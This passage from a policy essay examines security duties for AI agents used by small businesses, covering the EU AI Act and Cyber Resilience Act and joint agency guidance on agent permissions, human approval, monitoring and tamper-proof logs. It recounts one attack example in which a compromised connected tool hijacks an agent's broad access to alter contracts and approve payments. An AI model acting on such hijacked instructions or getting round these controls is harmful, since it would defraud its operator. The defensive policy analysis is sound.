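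How the Act applies to OpenClaw, the volunteer project, would depend on who controls its releases and whether they earn money from it. The Act does not cover an individual who publishes an agent for free. If a company builds the volunteers' code into a product it sells, it must make the whole product comply and check the free components it uses.

The owners with the least legal protection may therefore be those whose agents take the most skill to configure. A company manages the servers for a hosted agent, while an owner who installs an agent from a volunteer project manages everything herself.

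### What six security agencies recommend

On 1 May 2026, security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint guidance on agents, as the American cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) announced. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, published by the Australian agency ASD's ACSC, imposes no legal duties. The agencies wrote it for governments, critical infrastructure and industry. It divides the work into four stages and names the main audience for each: developers for design, developers and vendors for development, and vendors and deploying organisations for both deployment and operation.

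| Designing and developing an agent | Deploying and operating it |
|---|---|
| Give each agent its own cryptographic identity | Model the threats, using specialist catalogues of attacks on AI |
| Limit its permissions to the minimum for approved tasks | Begin with little access and autonomy, and expand them gradually |
| Build in human approval, interruption and ways to undo actions | Decide which actions need human approval, and who is accountable for errors |
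| Include fail-safe defaults and ways to contain failures | Make the agent stop and consult a person when uncertain |
| Stop agents from changing their own privileges | Issue credentials for high-impact actions only when needed |
| Test agents with simulated attacks | Monitor internal processes as well as results, and test the agent's defences regularly |
| Record what agents do by default | Keep agents isolated and unable to alter their logs |

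Following the right-hand column takes a lot of skill. The deployment and operation stages contain about 60 recommendations. The bakery owner could follow a few of them, such as giving the agent little access at first, telling it what it must not do and approving important actions herself. She couldn't set up independent monitoring systems that check each other, or require "fresh cryptographic proofs before every privileged call". An appendix adds prerequisites for an organisation to consider before it brings in any agent, including a tested incident response plan.

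The agencies were writing for organisations like hospitals and power companies, which should have people who can do this work, and not for a bakery. But they address "secure by default" to vendors and deploying organisations together, without saying which of them should choose the settings. A vendor could reasonably assume that its customers will restrict the agent, while a customer assumes that the vendor already has.

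In one of the guidance's examples, an organisation lets an agent handle purchases and gives it broad access to finances, email and contracts "to reduce friction". It reviews those permissions only once, at the start. An attacker later takes over a minor tool connected to the agent and uses the agent's access to change contracts and approve payments. The customer makes the mistake here, but a vendor could have made it less likely by offering narrower access or permissions that expire.

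The agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive information. If the bakery owner followed this advice strictly, she wouldn't use an agent for her payroll or customers' payments, the tasks she most wants help with.

The agencies describe the relevant standards as immature. They refer readers to general frameworks from NIST, the American standards institute, on managing AI risk, developing software securely and checking every request on a network. These frameworks help a specialist organise the work, but they don't specify what an office agent may do when someone first installs it. The agencies also list a European standard with baseline security requirements for AI models and systems.

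### Providers and deployers in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 divides duties between providers and deployers. Providers develop an AI system, or have it developed, and supply it under their own name, while deployers use one in their work. Many of the Act's strictest duties apply to uses it classes as high-risk, such as selecting job applicants. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

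Chasing late invoices isn't on the high-risk list. But if the owner used her agent to rank applicants for a job at the counter, she could become the deployer of a high-risk system, and she would have to be the competent person. Article 25 could also make her the provider if she had changed a general-purpose system's purpose in a way that made it high-risk.

Under the 2024 text, most of the high-risk duties were to begin on 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing them as part of a package to simplify EU technology law, so the original date needs checking against the current text.

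### Who should be responsible

The main argument for putting the duty on makers is that they can fix a fault once for everyone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100,000 owners each need two hours to find and correct an unsafe setting. That is 200,000 hours of work, and many owners will get it wrong or never start. An engineer at the company might change the default in a week. Chrome's redesigned warning is an example of such a change working. There is much less evidence about legal duties to change defaults. No one has published a measurement of the effects of Britain's ban, and the EU's rule does not yet apply.

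Makers may also spend too little on safety if only their customers bear the losses. A new EU directive shifts some of those losses to manufacturers by making them liable for damage caused by defective products, even if they weren't at fault. According to the preamble to the Cyber Resilience Act, manufacturers can be liable in this way for failing to supply security updates. But the directive compensates individuals, so it would do little to recover money the bakery itself lost.

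Others argue that operators should bear responsibility because they know their own circumstances. The maker of an agent can't know that a $400 refund is normal for a cancelled wedding cake but suspicious for a loaf of bread. European data protection law also holds a business responsible for the personal data it handles, whatever software it uses.

This argument is convincing for decisions that depend on the business, such as the size of a refund, but weak for technical settings, such as which network connections the control page accepts. The owner already loses money if something goes wrong, so making her legally responsible gives her another reason to be careful but doesn't tell her what to change. Dietrich and colleagues' survey of administrators showed that even training doesn't entirely solve the problem. It would be sensible for makers to choose the settings that suit nearly everyone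 and leave owners the choices that depend on their business, described in terms they understand.

The third position is that strict duties burden small companies and open-source projects. Tsai (2026), in *Cyber Resilience Act*, quotes a post that calls the EU's coming requirements "extremely heavy", mainly because they mandate at least five years of free security updates. The post's author adds that this period restarts whenever someone buys a particular version. CircleID's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act Regime* goes further and calls the Act unworkable. Many developers may also not know what the Act requires. Muncaster (2026), in *Two-Thirds of Open Source Community Unaware of Cyber Resilience Act*, reports the Open Source Security Foundation's warning that 66% of open-source practitioners were unaware of the deadline and unready for it.

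The final rules answer part of this complaint. They exempt volunteers who don't earn money from their software, and they don't fine small companies for missing the 24-hour reporting deadline. The five-year period can also be shorter for a product that people will use for less time. Being unaware of a law doesn't show that complying with it is too expensive, and some of that 66% may have no duties under it. But Fermigier considers it unresolved who will pay the maintainers of free software for the extra work.

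Strict duties could also raise prices or remove features, and some owners might then move to tools that the law doesn't cover. Nobody seems to have measured this for agents. The expected-harm sum at least shows how much switching it would take to cancel the benefit. Suppose a rule cuts the average yearly loss with a paid agent from $300 to $100, but a share m of its users move to an unregulated agent that costs them $2,000. The new average is:

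100 × (1 − m) + 2,000 × m = 100 + 1,900m

This stays below $300 as long as m is less than about 10.5%, so the rule would help if one owner in twenty switched but do more harm than good if one in five did. The figures are invented, but regulators could estimate the real ones by tracking which agents people use before and after December 2027.

Lawmakers could reduce this risk without placing heavy duties on volunteers by regulating the companies that earn money from installing free agents. Beginners often get such an agent through a paid service, such as a rented server with one-click installation. The company selling the service could close the control page, require a login and install updates for all its customers. The Cyber Resilience Act may not require this, because the company may count as providing a service instead of selling a product.
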